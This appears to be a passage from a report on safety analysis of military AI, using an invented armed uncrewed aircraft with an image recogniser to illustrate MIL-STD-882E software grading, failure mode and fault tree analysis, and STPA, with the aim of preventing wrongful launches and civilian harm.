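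Near the town, a limit check that wrongly reports "inside" could permit a release over homes, so the severity is again catastrophic. If the operator's map uses the same satellite receiver as the check, the operator can't notice the error. The check is then in category 1 or 2, and the index is 1 in both cases. A second, independent measure of position, such as a comparison of the camera picture with stored maps, could move the check to category 3 and the index to 2.

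At sea, a position error of a few hundred metres has negligible severity at most, and the check would need only safety testing. But a check stuck on "inside" is more dangerous even there, because only the operator could then prevent an attack on a ship in neutral waters. Designers who grade the check by its worst failure would therefore give it a strict index in both settings.

The grade of the release switch depends on how the designers build it. If it consists of two relays in series, one closed by the operator's approval and the other by the limit check, it contains no software and so has no control category. Engineers then estimate how likely it is to close by itself and use the risk table, where even a probability below one in a million leaves a medium risk. If a processor or programmable chip controls when the switch connects the power, its instructions count as software under the standard.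 Nothing after the switch can stop the missile, so that software is autonomous and its index is 1.

The requirements for an index of 1 are much easier to meet for the switch and the limit check than for the recogniser. A short conventional program can compare a position with a boundary or require two approvals, and reviewers can read it in full. The designers therefore have good reason to leave the final decision to such a program, or to relays, and to give the recogniser no other path to the missile.

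### What an error rate can establish

The argument against assigning probabilities to software failures is weaker for an image recogniser, because its errors are common enough to measure. Testers can show it 10,000 labelled pictures and count its errors. But having an error rate to put into the probability table may not justify skipping the control categories.

Demonstrating a very low error rate takes a lot of testing. If testers show the model *N* independent, representative pictures and see no dangerous error, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 3/*N*. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 pictures, and below one in a million about three million. A hundred video frames of the same lorry don't count as a hundred independent pictures.

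The level of risk also depends on the unit used to measure probability. Suppose the model makes one dangerous error per million objects, each error kills somebody, and the aircraft examines 10,000 objects per flight. The accident is remote and the risk is serious when probability is measured per object, but the probability per flight is about 1 percent (1 − 0.999999^10,000), which makes the accident occasional and the risk high. Under the standard, programmes may choose the unit but must document how they define probability.

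Even a sound error rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. An enemy can disguise a launcher as a lorry, and a retrained model's error rate must be measured again. The case for grading functions by how much the software controls therefore mostly holds for learned models. Commanders and operators still need to know the error rate, but designers should not use a low one to justify less analysis.

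The standard's appendix on software offers a rough way to rate a defect found in testing by counting the barriers that remain. If the defect could contribute to a catastrophic or critical accident, the risk is high when no independent interlock (a device that blocks a dangerous action) remains. It is serious when one interlock or human action remains, medium when two remain and low when three remain. A recogniser that mistakes buses for launchers inside the boundary would be a serious risk if an operator had to give approval, and a high risk otherwise.

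### How well the method fits machine learning

Green (2023) notes in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* that MIL-STD-882E has no guidance on machine learning. An Air Force command drafted a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. Its cover letter, which Green quotes, called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" on AI and machine learning because it relied on the old premise that software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. That explanation is only partly right, because a trained network that no longer learns will usually give the same output for the same input. The difficulty is that nobody can work out that output by reading the program. The draft was also meant to contain a separate criticality matrix and index for AI, but both were unfinished.

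Navy safety engineers tried the existing method on an invented system in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021). Two robots walk through a city to deliver hazardous packages to one particular person. On the final stretch, an image-recognition network takes over the navigation and looks for the recipient's side profile among people who may look similar. A delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic accident, so the network performs much the same task as the aircraft's recogniser. The engineers found no gap in the functional hazard analysis when used to find safety functions. They could assign the severity, control category and index in the usual way, whether or not a function used machine learning.

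The code analysis that an index of 1 requires is less informative for neural networks. In ordinary software, analysts examine the program's decisions. For example, "release only if approved and inside the boundary" contains two conditions, and testers can check that each one changes the outcome by itself, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. A neural network's program consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers fixed by training. Reviewers could find every line correct and still not know whether the network will mistake a bus for a launcher.

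Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that developers would probably be unable to complete the index 1 work for such a function. Exhaustive testing is impractical because even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 dots has about 10^30 versions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. The Navy's ordnance safety office, which funded the study, also asked what architecture or design analysis would mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of the network. An index of 2 still requires those analyses, so lowering the index by one step removes only part of the difficulty.

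One reply is to keep the grades and replace the tasks. Green describes 14 tasks that Nagy later developed for the Navy, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Which tasks developers carry out depends on how much confidence the programme needs in the function. The 2021 study gives an idea of the questions involved. Developers first have to justify using machine learning, since ordinary code may be able to do the job. They then have to explain where the training data came from and whether an outside reviewer will examine the data, and consider whether corrupted data from another part of the system would call for extra training. These questions cover what shapes a model's behaviour, so they are more useful than reading its program line by line. But answering them doesn't establish how the model will behave in a new town.

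The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), an advisory to the offices that manage its aircraft, warns that traditional testing and analysis may be insufficient for learned software, which typically does not meet every verification expectation in the military's airworthiness handbook. The advisory does not rule out learned software in safety-critical functions, but it says programme offices may need special architectures and a tailored set of standards, and recommends that they consult the Air Force's specialists early.

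This advice is reasonable because designers can still change an architecture early in a programme. But the advisory doesn't specify which architectures are good enough, so the answer depends heavily on the specialists.

Under the 2012 standard, a programme that cannot finish the index 1 work has to record a high risk. With ordinary software, the manager can usually spend more money and complete the analysis. With a learned model, the analysis may be impossible at any price, in which case the manager has to accept the high risk or change the design.

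### Lowering the grade by adding a person

Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend changing the design so that a person, or conventional hardware or software, checks the model's output. A function whose failure would be catastrophic can then move from category 1 or 2 to category 3, and its index from 1 to 2, so the programme no longer has to do the code analysis. The added check makes the system safer if it works.

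Adding a person to the design can change a function's grade, even if that person cannot catch the error. For example, an operator who had to judge 200 proposed targets a day from pictures that arrive three seconds late might miss most of the wrong ones, but the developers would still have less work to do on the recogniser. Experiments are needed to find out how well people perform at this kind of approval, and using the matrix does not require any.

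Category 3 requires independent mechanisms that can respond in the time available, so a hurried operator with a poor picture of the situation should not qualify as one. The standard also advises programmes not to rely on procedures and training alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. However, a programme short of time has an obvious reason to interpret the category loosely, and the standard leaves room for this because it gives no figure for how often an operator must catch an error and its appendix counts a human action as equal to an interlock.

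A fairly simple remedy would be to start the recogniser at an index of 1 and relax it only after a trial. Testers could slip wrong labels into realistic missions, with the delays and workload operators would face in use, and measure how many the operators reject. If the operators missed too many, the index would stay at 1. Testing a conventional check such as the geographic limit is easier, because engineers can feed it false positions and see whether it blocks the release.

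The index determines how much analysis a function gets but not what protection it needs, so a developer could complete all the index 1 work on a function that has no backup. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) similarly finds that MIL-STD-882E does little to define which protective measures suit which level of risk, and proposes using ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, alongside it.

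### The revision of the standard

The Department of Defense chartered a working group in September 2021 to revise the standard or find a replacement. According to Hales, the group identified 31 standards from outside government and found only one that might serve. The group rejected that standard in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require officials to approve risks before exposing people to them. In March 2023 the department's standardization council told the group to ask outside bodies what they could offer, since federal agencies must use non-government standards where that is lawful and practical. The council also asked for a list of the existing standard's gaps. The group's technical members began that list in May and expected to take two or three months.

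The amendment of September 2023, which added civilian harm, was a separate and quicker project. None of the changes Hales lists affects the software tables. In October 2024 DeLuca and Vega reported the 62 gaps and a series of six meetings to review them. Cancelling the standard was still an option. If the council approved a revision instead, the Air Force would prepare MIL-STD-882F in stages and then decide what to leave for a later MIL-STD-882G. Mutuel listed machine learning and civilian harm among the topics for 882F.

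MIL-STD-882F does not appear to have come out. The best evidence is a U.S. Air Force (2026) publication dated 1 May 2026, which still referred to MIL-STD-882E for high safety risks. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* web page also names 882E as the standard and describes the working group as updating it. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended 2012 edition as the most current version. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* shows no later edition either, but this is weaker evidence because its list also omits the 2023 amendment.

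In the meantime, some organisations are writing their own rules. Mutuel judged that the Army's safety requirements were probably not adapted to AI, and her office began revising its software safety regulation, including the criteria for control categories and levels of rigor. Civil aviation has moved slowly. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes guidelines for machine learning in aircraft that are planned by a committee formed in 2019. By August 2025 the committee had published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, but not the guidelines.

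Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a claims-based assurance framework for military AI, in which developers state what must be true of the system and supply evidence for each statement. A claim about the armed aircraft might be that its recogniser does not label buses as launchers in daylight in a particular area. The evidence could combine test results, training data records and design features, which suits a learned model better than a fixed requirement to analyse code. Reviewers also have more to do, because they must judge whether the evidence supports the claim as well as whether the developers finished their tasks.

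## Tracing component failures with failure tables and fault trees

Grading a function determines how much analysis and testing it gets, but doesn't identify which failures, alone or together, would lead to a loss. To find those failures, engineers mainly use failure mode and effects analysis, which works forward from a failed component to the consequences, and fault tree analysis, which works back from one loss to the failures that could cause it.

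### Working forward from each component

The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) was long the main American military guide to failure mode and effects analysis, though the department later cancelled it. Engineers following it define the system and its missions, diagram how the parts depend on each other, and fill in a worksheet. On the worksheet they list the ways each part could fail and how each failure would affect the part, the assembly around it and the whole system. They also record how the crew would notice the failure, what would compensate for it, and how severe the worst result could be. A standard list helps them avoid missing failure modes such as operating too early, failing to start on time, working intermittently, failing to stop, losing output and giving degraded output.

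Separating the failure modes can greatly change the estimated probability of system failure. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of two amplifiers working side by side, each with a failure probability of 0.001. If any amplifier failure brought down the system, the probability of system failure would be about 0.002. But 90 percent of the failures only break the circuit through one amplifier, and the other keeps working. Counting only the remaining 10 percent gives a probability of 0.0002.

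The next table covers the armed aircraft near the town, with a bus parked just outside the permitted area. Each row describes a single failure, with everything else working.

| Part and failure mode | Immediate effect | Final effect | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera freezes | Recogniser and operator get an old picture | Limit check still blocks an attack on the bus | Perhaps, if the scene stops moving |
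| Recogniser labels the bus as the target | Wrong proposal on the operator's screen | Operator refuses it | Yes |
| Radio link drops out | No pictures and no approval | No attack, and the target may escape | Yes, at once |
| Limit check sticks on "inside" | Check permits release anywhere | None, because the operator approves no attack on the bus | Not while the aircraft is inside the boundary |
| Limit check sticks on "outside" | Check blocks every release | The target may escape | Yes, at the first attempted attack |
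| Release switch closes by itself | Power reaches the missile | Missile launches, perhaps at the bus | Only after launch |

The switch is the only single point of failure for an attack on the bus, meaning its failure causes the loss and nothing else compensates for it. The 1980 procedure requires a separate list of such points. An engineer who read the table one row at a time would wrongly conclude that the recogniser is harmless.

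The procedure considers each failure on its own, but if nobody can detect a failure, engineers must also work out what a second one would do. A limit check stuck on "inside" is one such failure. If the second failure is a wrong label, nobody is hurt as long as the operator refuses the proposal. The attack on the bus requires a third failure, the operator approving the proposal. Working forward through every combination soon becomes impractical, because a system with 100 failure modes has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

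The 1980 procedure also excludes software. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts the method by adding failures such as a wrong prediction, a skipped check, a late request for human help and an action outside the system's authority. These additions make the worksheet more useful for the recogniser, but they don't solve the problem of combined failures.

Engineers can also fill in a worksheet without doing much to improve the design. The foreword to the 1980 procedure acknowledged this criticism of the method, which arose mainly because engineers did the analysis too late and in isolation from the designers.

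### Working back from one loss

Fault trees came out of American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. For the Minuteman nuclear missile, analysts drew only three trees, which covered inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and faulty launch. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, these three gave a complete overview of the system. The US nuclear regulator published a standard guide to the method, the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981).

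Analysts begin by defining the unwanted event precisely. They then identify its immediate causes, without jumping to the root cause, and do the same for each cause. They stop at basic events, which they don't break down further. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur.

For the armed aircraft, suppose the unwanted event is a missile launch at a protected object outside the permitted area. The object could be the bus, a neutral ship or a friendly vehicle. The tree looks like this:

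- Missile launches at a protected object (OR)
  - Release switch closes by itself
  - Release switch receives both permissions (AND)
    - Limit check wrongly reports "inside"
    - Operator approves the attack (AND)
      - Recogniser labels the object as a target
      - Operator misses the mistake

Analysts next reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets. As *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains, these are the smallest sets of basic events that can together produce the unwanted event. The aircraft has two. One contains only the switch failure, and the other contains the recogniser's error, the operator's miss and the limit check's failure. A switch failure combined with a recogniser error would also cause a launch, but that set is not minimal because the switch failure alone is enough.

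A fault tree for the target's escape has a very different structure. Stamatelatos and colleagues compare two faults in a pipe with two valves in a row. Unwanted flow occurs only if both valves let it through, but a blockage at either one stops wanted flow. Similarly, the aircraft can attack only if its recogniser, link, operator, limit check and switch all work, so each is a single point of failure for the mission.

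### Putting numbers in the tree

The following probabilities are invented. They apply to one encounter, in which the armed aircraft's camera passes over a protected object outside the boundary.

| Basic event | Symbol | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser labels the object as a target | *R* | 0.02 |
| Operator misses the mistake | *O* | 0.3 |
| Limit check wrongly reports "inside" | *L* | 0.05 |
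| Release switch closes by itself | *S* | 0.000001 |

If the events are independent, the probability of a wrongful launch is about

*P* = *R* × *O* × *L* + *S* = 0.0003 + 0.000001 = 0.000301,

or one in 3,300 encounters. Adding the two terms counts twice the rare case in which both happen, so it slightly overstates the total, here by less than one part in a million.

The probability depends heavily on the definition of the unwanted event. If the bus is inside the boundary, even a correct limit check returns "inside" and provides no protection. *L* is then 1, and the probability rises 20-fold to about 0.006. An analyst who drew the tree only for objects outside the boundary would miss most of the danger on a mission with buses on both sides.

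### Which component matters most

Importance measures rank components by their effect on the total. Three common ones can put the same components in different orders.

- Birnbaum importance is the probability of the loss if the component certainly fails, minus the probability if it never fails.
- Fussell-Vesely importance is the combined probability of the minimal cut sets that contain the component, divided by the total probability of the loss.
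- Risk achievement worth is the probability of the loss if the component certainly fails, divided by the present probability.

Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory* that the literature does not always define such measures consistently. For example, some analysts give risk achievement worth as a difference, but the figures here are ratios.

| Component | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
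|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | 0.015 | 99.7% | 50 |
| Operator | 0.001 | 99.7% | 3.3 |
| Limit check | 0.006 | 99.7% | 20 |
| Release switch | almost 1 | 0.3% | 3,300 |

For the recogniser, the risk achievement worth is (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.000001) / 0.000301, or about 50.

The Birnbaum measure is roughly the chance that a failure of the component leads to a launch. A wrong label leads to a launch about once in 67 times, because the operator and the limit check usually stop it. A switch that closes by itself almost always causes a launch. Designers can use this measure to find components with too little protection behind them.

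Fussell-Vesely importance indicates where an improvement would reduce the present risk. Almost all of that risk comes from the recogniser, the operator and the limit check failing together. Halving any one of their failure probabilities would cut the total to about 0.000151, so the designers can choose whichever is cheapest to improve. Making the switch perfect would reduce the total by only 0.3 percent.

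Risk achievement worth is more useful for deciding which components must not get worse. The switch contributes almost nothing to the risk now, but only because it is extremely reliable. If a poor repair raised its failure probability to one in a thousand, the total risk would more than quadruple. Designers should therefore protect and inspect the switch, even though they have little reason to improve it.

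A component with a low risk achievement worth can still be important. The operator's figure is only 3.3 because the operator already misses three mistakes in ten, but removing the operator would more than triple the risk. For the recogniser, operator and limit check, the measure is close to one divided by the failure probability, so it tends to rank the least reliable of them last.

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, nuclear safety analysts usually use Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth to rank components, and an expert panel decides the final ranking. The aircraft's designers would need similar judgement, because a component can rank first on one measure and last on another.

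### Jamming and other common causes

Now suppose the enemy jams both the radio link and satellite navigation. The force has responded to earlier jamming by letting the aircraft attack without an operator's approval, so *O* rises to 1. The limit check has a poor estimate of its position and fails half the time, so *L* rises to 0.5. The total becomes

*P* = 0.02 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.000001 = 0.010001,

or about one wrongful launch in 100 encounters. Losing the operator multiplies the risk by about 3.3 and weakening the limit check multiplies it by 10, which together make it about 33 times higher. The recogniser is exactly as accurate as before.

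| Component | Birnbaum, normal | Birnbaum, jammed | Risk achievement worth, normal | Risk achievement worth, jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | 0.015 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Operator | 0.001 | 0.01 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Limit check | 0.006 | 0.02 | 20 | 2 |
| Release switch | almost 1 | 0.99 | 3,300 | 100 |

The recogniser's risk achievement worth has not changed, because the present risk and the risk with a failed recogniser have risen by the same factor. Its Fussell-Vesely importance was already nearly 100 percent. A designer who used only these two measures would see no change in the recogniser, even though half of its wrong labels now lead to a launch. The Birnbaum figure does show the change, so designers should include it when they compare settings.

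Jamming also raises the average risk, even if it is uncommon. Suppose it affects one encounter in ten. The average probability of a wrongful launch is then 0.9 × 0.000301 + 0.1 × 0.010001, or about 0.0013, and jammed encounters account for nearly four fifths of it. Because both safeguards are more likely to fail under jamming, averaging each component's failure probability separately before multiplying underestimates the risk. With averages of 0.37 for the operator and 0.095 for the limit check, that method gives only 0.0007.

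When one cause makes several components fail at about the same time, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The cause could be, for example, a design flaw, a mistake in installation or maintenance, or a harsh environment. Stamatelatos and colleagues reserve the term for failures whose causes the fault tree does not already show as separate events. In their example, three redundant components each have a failure probability of 0.001. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is one in a billion. If 1 percent of failures have a cause that affects all three (a fraction called the beta factor), the probability is about 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

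The aircraft's release switch could have the same weakness. Its failure probability of one in a million might come from two relays in series, each of which closes by itself with a probability of 0.001. If the beta factor is 1 percent, perhaps because both relays came from one bad batch, the switch's failure probability rises to about 11 in a million. That is about 11 times what simple multiplication gives, but the designers can tolerate it because the total is still only about 0.00031.

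When designers know about a common cause, they should put it in the tree. Jamming can be a separate event that changes both *O* and *L*. So can a staff officer's mistake in entering the boundary, which would put the same wrong line in the limit check and on the operator's map.

### Why the numbers are weaker for AI

An AI component has no fixed failure probability that designers can look up as they might for a relay. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a model that no longer learns and always gives the same answer to the same input. Its failure probability is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

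*P*(failure) = sum, over all inputs *x* that the model gets wrong, of *P*(*x*).

The failure probability can therefore change even when the model does not. Suppose the recogniser mislabels half of all buses and 1 percent of other civilian vehicles. Its error rate is about 0.02 where buses make up 2 percent of the traffic. The rate rises to about 0.11 beside a bus station where they make up 20 percent, and the total risk is more than five times higher. The National Academies find the same problem in medicine, where an imaging system trained at a university hospital may make more errors at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

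Field reports may not supply the missing failure rate. Pan and colleagues note that organisations rarely record how much a system has been used, so a count of failures cannot be turned into a rate. Ten wrong labels in a month could be a good or a terrible result, depending on how many objects the recogniser examined.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) explains that the standard calculation assumes independence because the gates are supposed to represent all the dependencies. But if the recogniser mistakes a bus for a launcher because the two look alike, the operator may make the same mistake. If the operator misses 80 percent of the recogniser's actual mistakes, the total is about 0.0008, not 0.0003. Testers who slip wrong labels into trial missions should therefore use the recogniser's own mistakes, because random ones would overstate how many the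 operator catches.

Using several AI components can make this problem worse. Pan and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities was invalid. If designers required a second copy of the recogniser to agree with the first, multiplying would replace 0.02 with 0.0004 and reduce the total to 0.000007, even though identical copies make the same mistakes.

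A third difficulty is that rare losses take many tests to measure directly. By the 3/*N* rule used earlier for error rates, showing that wrongful launches occur in fewer than three in 10,000 encounters would take about 10,000 independent encounters without one. Testing the parts separately takes far fewer tests. A thousand pictures would produce about 20 recogniser errors, enough for a rough estimate of the recogniser's error rate. But multiplying the results for each part assumes that the parts fail independently, which may be false.

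Very small totals are especially suspect. Stamatelatos and colleagues call probabilities of one in a billion or lower "fictitious" and say they usually mean the analysts have missed a more likely way for the event to occur.

### Using the tree when the numbers are poor

Designers can replace an uncertain number with a bound. Three events cannot all happen more often than the least likely of them. If *R* is 0.02, the three-part cut set can't have a probability above 0.02, however strongly the failures depend on each other. The total is therefore at most about 0.02, or 66 times the original estimate. A force that could accept that figure would not need to settle whether the failures are independent, though few forces would accept one wrongful launch in 50 encounters. The bound fails if the value of *R* is wrong for the setting. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu,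 2026) argues for treating AI as a dependent source of failure and proposes estimating a network's failure probability separately for each range of inputs. For the recogniser, that would mean separate figures for open water, empty roads and crowded streets.

Sensitivity analysis is often more informative. Designers change one probability at a time, or several together, and see whether their decision changes. Suppose *R* could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1, *O* from 0.1 to 1, and *L* from 0.01 to 0.5. The total then runs from 0.000011 to 0.05, which is too wide a range to quote 0.000301 as the aircraft's risk. Yet even at the lowest values, the three-part cut set accounts for about 90 percent of the total, so the conclusion that the switch is a minor source of present risk is much firmer than the total. This is fairly typical. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer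 than 20 percent of the basic events contributed over 90 percent of the risk, and that the importances tended to fall into groups so far apart that precise data made little difference.

The calculation can also work backwards, from an acceptable total failure rate to a requirement for each part. Pai does this for a civil aircraft system that uses a learned detector to find No Entry signs at airports. The safety assessment allows missed signs at a rate of 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 signs because the aircraft is assumed to meet two signs on an average flight.

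If the force will accept one wrongful launch in 10,000 encounters with the armed aircraft, the recogniser may mislabel at most about one protected object in 150. Under jamming, the limit is one in 5,000. By the 3/*N* rule, testers would need about 450 independent pictures without an error to support the first requirement and about 15,000 to support the second. These requirements depend on the figures for the operator and the limit check, but they give the recogniser's developers a definite target. Restoring the other safeguards may be easier than making the recogniser 33 times better, so the designers have a reason to consider it.

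The tree is useful even without numbers. Designers can look first for cut sets with a single event, such as a failure of the release switch. For each larger set, they can list what every event depends on. The recogniser needs the camera, the operator needs the camera, the radio link and enough time, and the limit check needs satellite navigation and a correct boundary. Jamming the radio and navigation signals removes the operator as a safeguard and weakens the limit check, so little remains of the three apparent safeguards except the recogniser. This is probably the most valuable result in the example.

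Leaving out the numbers altogether, however, makes it harder to decide which of several weak parts to fix first. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA calculated an unacceptably low probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the result discouraged the agency from further numerical risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the meantime, NASA relied on failure mode and effects analysis and other methods without probabilities, which can still identify a weak part.

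Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that replacing fault trees and failure tables with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, weakens the safety case for military AI. Their argument is persuasive for the armed aircraft, since provoking a wrong label would not reveal that jamming affects both the operator and the limit check. But red-teaming could reveal a disguise that no analyst thought to include in the tree, so designers have good reason to use it alongside fault trees and failure tables.

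Analysts can find omissions in a fault tree by comparing it with records of past failures, but the tree still contains only events they thought of and considered realistic. An analyst who asks only what might fail could easily leave out a launch based on a ten-minute-old approval, because every part of the aircraft may be working as designed.

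## Finding unsafe commands when nothing has broken

A missile could launch on a ten-minute-old approval in the following way. The armed aircraft's operator approves an attack on a military vehicle near the town while the enemy is jamming satellite navigation. The geographic limit check can't confirm the aircraft's position, so the release switch stays open. The operator sees no launch, assumes the attack is off, and then loses the radio link. Ten minutes later the jamming stops. The check correctly reports "inside", the switch still holds the approval, and the missile launches. It hits the approved vehicle, which has since parked beside a full bus.

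Every part worked as its designers intended, and the approval was sound when the operator gave it. The earlier fault tree would not cover this accident, because its unwanted event was a launch at a protected object, and here the aircraft fired at a legitimate target.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it in the early 2000s. Analysts treat safety as a matter of control and look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and for safe commands that are not carried out properly.

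### The four steps

Analysts first agree with the system's stakeholders on the losses to prevent, then list the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards, each describing the whole system rather than a component. This example needs only two. The aircraft might launch a missile when people or property that the force must not hit are within range of the explosion, or it might be unable to attack an approved target in time. Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the aircraft must not launch a missile when civilians are within range of the explosion".

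The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The commander gives the operator a mission and a boundary, the operator sends commands to the aircraft, and the aircraft's software controls the release switch. Pictures, positions and the missile's status travel back up. Each controller has rules for choosing commands and a process model, which is its information about the current state of what it controls (in a person, a mental model). An analyst can use the diagram alone to find a controller that lacks the feedback to choose safely, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same device.

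In the third step, analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

- Nobody gives the command when the situation requires it.
- Someone gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon.

The description has to state the real circumstances, because the same command can be safe in one situation and deadly in another. An unsafe command should stay on the list even if a safeguard already exists. The limit check may block an attack on a bus outside the boundary, but the check might not be working, and the designers still don't want the operator to approve the attack.

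In the fourth step, analysts explain how each unsafe command could come about. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule, obeyed an unsafe command from a higher-level controller, or had a process model that didn't match reality. Analysts also consider how a safe command could go wrong on its way to the equipment. STPA therefore still includes component failures, as one cause among several.

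### Following "release weapon" through the steps

The operator approves an attack by sending the command "release weapon". The table gives one unsafe case of each kind and a requirement that follows from it. The time limits are invented.

| Kind | When the command is unsafe | Possible loss | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | A confirmed launcher is about to fire on friendly troops and the operator does nothing | Troops die and the target escapes | The screen must show each confirmed target and the time left to attack it |
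| Given wrongly | The object is a bus, or people are standing beside the target | Civilians die | The operator must have a live view of the target and the area around it |
| Wrong time or order | The operator is looking at an old picture, and people have since entered the street | Civilians die | The aircraft must reject a command based on a picture more than two seconds old |
| Wrong duration | The approval stays valid after the scene has changed | Civilians die | The approval must lapse after ten seconds |

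A command that takes effect at once has no duration, so analysts often leave the fourth kind blank. It applies here because the switch stores the approval. The programmers may have had a good reason, such as keeping a brief loss of position from making the force miss an attack. At sea, with a live link and few ships nearby, the rule might do no harm.

The fourth step reveals two more problems. The operator's mental model was wrong because the aircraft did not report that it still held an approval. Even with a correct model, the operator could not have cancelled the approval after the link failed. The aircraft should therefore display any stored approval and delete it as soon as the link drops.

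The six parts in the earlier tables did not include the memory that holds the approval. That memory is an important component, even though it may be only a few lines of software.

These requirements conflict to some extent. If jamming interrupts the aircraft's position data every few seconds, approvals will keep lapsing and the target may escape. STPA reveals this conflict but doesn't resolve it. The designers could allow a longer time limit at sea than near a town, or ask the commander which loss matters more.

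### The American missile defence assessment

The US Missile Defense Agency used STPA to check whether its Ballistic Missile Defense System could launch an interceptor by accident. The system joined radars, ships, command software and ground-based missiles, many from separate programmes. Each programme had managed its own safety, but combining the parts created new risks. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes the work using a fictional interceptor system.

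The "fire enable" command tells a launch station to start accepting launch instructions. If nobody sends it, no missile launches, which may harm the mission but can't cause an accidental launch. If someone sends it wrongly or too early, the station becomes ready when it should not be. If it arrives out of order with "fire disable", the station may stay ready. The command has no duration, so the fourth kind of unsafe command, one that stops too soon or lasts too long, does not apply. An analyst who had listed "an enemy missile gets through" as a loss would have classed the missing command as unsafe too.

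The analysts then looked for ways the wrong command could arise. The fire control computer was meant to send "fire enable" when an operator entered "weapons free" and the system was following at least one active track (a detected object). Operators could choose when a track became inactive, for example after a period without radar contact or after the predicted time of impact. If an operator switched off all these options, old tracks stayed active indefinitely. Entering "weapons free" by mistake would then enable the launch station at once, even with no threat in the sky.

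The second case involved routine tests with a simulated interceptor. The launch station reported whether it was connected to a simulator or a live missile, but the report took a moment to arrive. During that delay, the computer could send a test command to a live station even though, as in the first case, no part had failed.

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, adds a third case from the same assessment. The system sends "fire enable", then identifies the target as friendly and sends "fire disable" on a different channel. If "fire enable" is delayed and arrives last, the station remains enabled. The armed aircraft would have the same weakness if approvals and cancellations were sent over different radios. Numbering the messages and ignoring any older than the newest one received would remove this weakness.

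These cases are specific enough for engineers to fix, which is a point in the method's favour. But Pereira and colleagues don't say how many problems were found in the real system, or compare the results with a fault tree of it. Their paper is better evidence that STPA can be used on a large weapon system than that it works better than the alternatives.

### Combining STPA with the military standard

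The Army's aviation safety office uses STPA alongside MIL-STD-882E, partly because it expects AI to make some hazards harder to analyse. Mutuel describes how the office links STPA's four steps to the standard's eight elements. The losses, hazards and unsafe commands help identify risks in the setting where soldiers will use the system, and the loss scenarios lead to requirements and test cases.

The office's example list of stakeholders includes commanders, aircrew, remote operators, maintenance staff, soldiers on the ground and noncombatants. It leaves out the enemy, whose attacks count as threats. Including noncombatants matters because they don't help write the system's requirements.

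The office tried the approach on its plans for future helicopters and "launched effects", which are small uncrewed aircraft that other aircraft release in flight. According to Mutuel, the analysis identified missing interfaces between parts of the system and produced test cases that covered several disciplines. The briefing does not include the number of missing interfaces or the hours of work. Mutuel also stresses that success depends on the participants, who need experience, training and a facilitator, and concludes that this kind of analysis offers "an avenue but not a complete solution" for AI.

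In the example, STPA identifies the stored approval as a danger, and the standard's tables then determine how much work it needs. The software gets the strictest index, 1, because the accident could kill people and nobody can intervene before launch while the link is down.

### Trials on machine-learning systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three systems that use machine learning. One was a linear regression model under development in the Netherlands to warn of sepsis in premature babies. Another used reinforcement learning, and the third used a text-to-image generator. The researchers were able to use STPA's main concepts and steps with a few adaptations, and they wrote a guide based on their experience for people without safety training. Four people tested an early draft of the guide. The study supports the view that analysts can use STPA on such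 systems, but the same researchers did the analyses and judged their usefulness.

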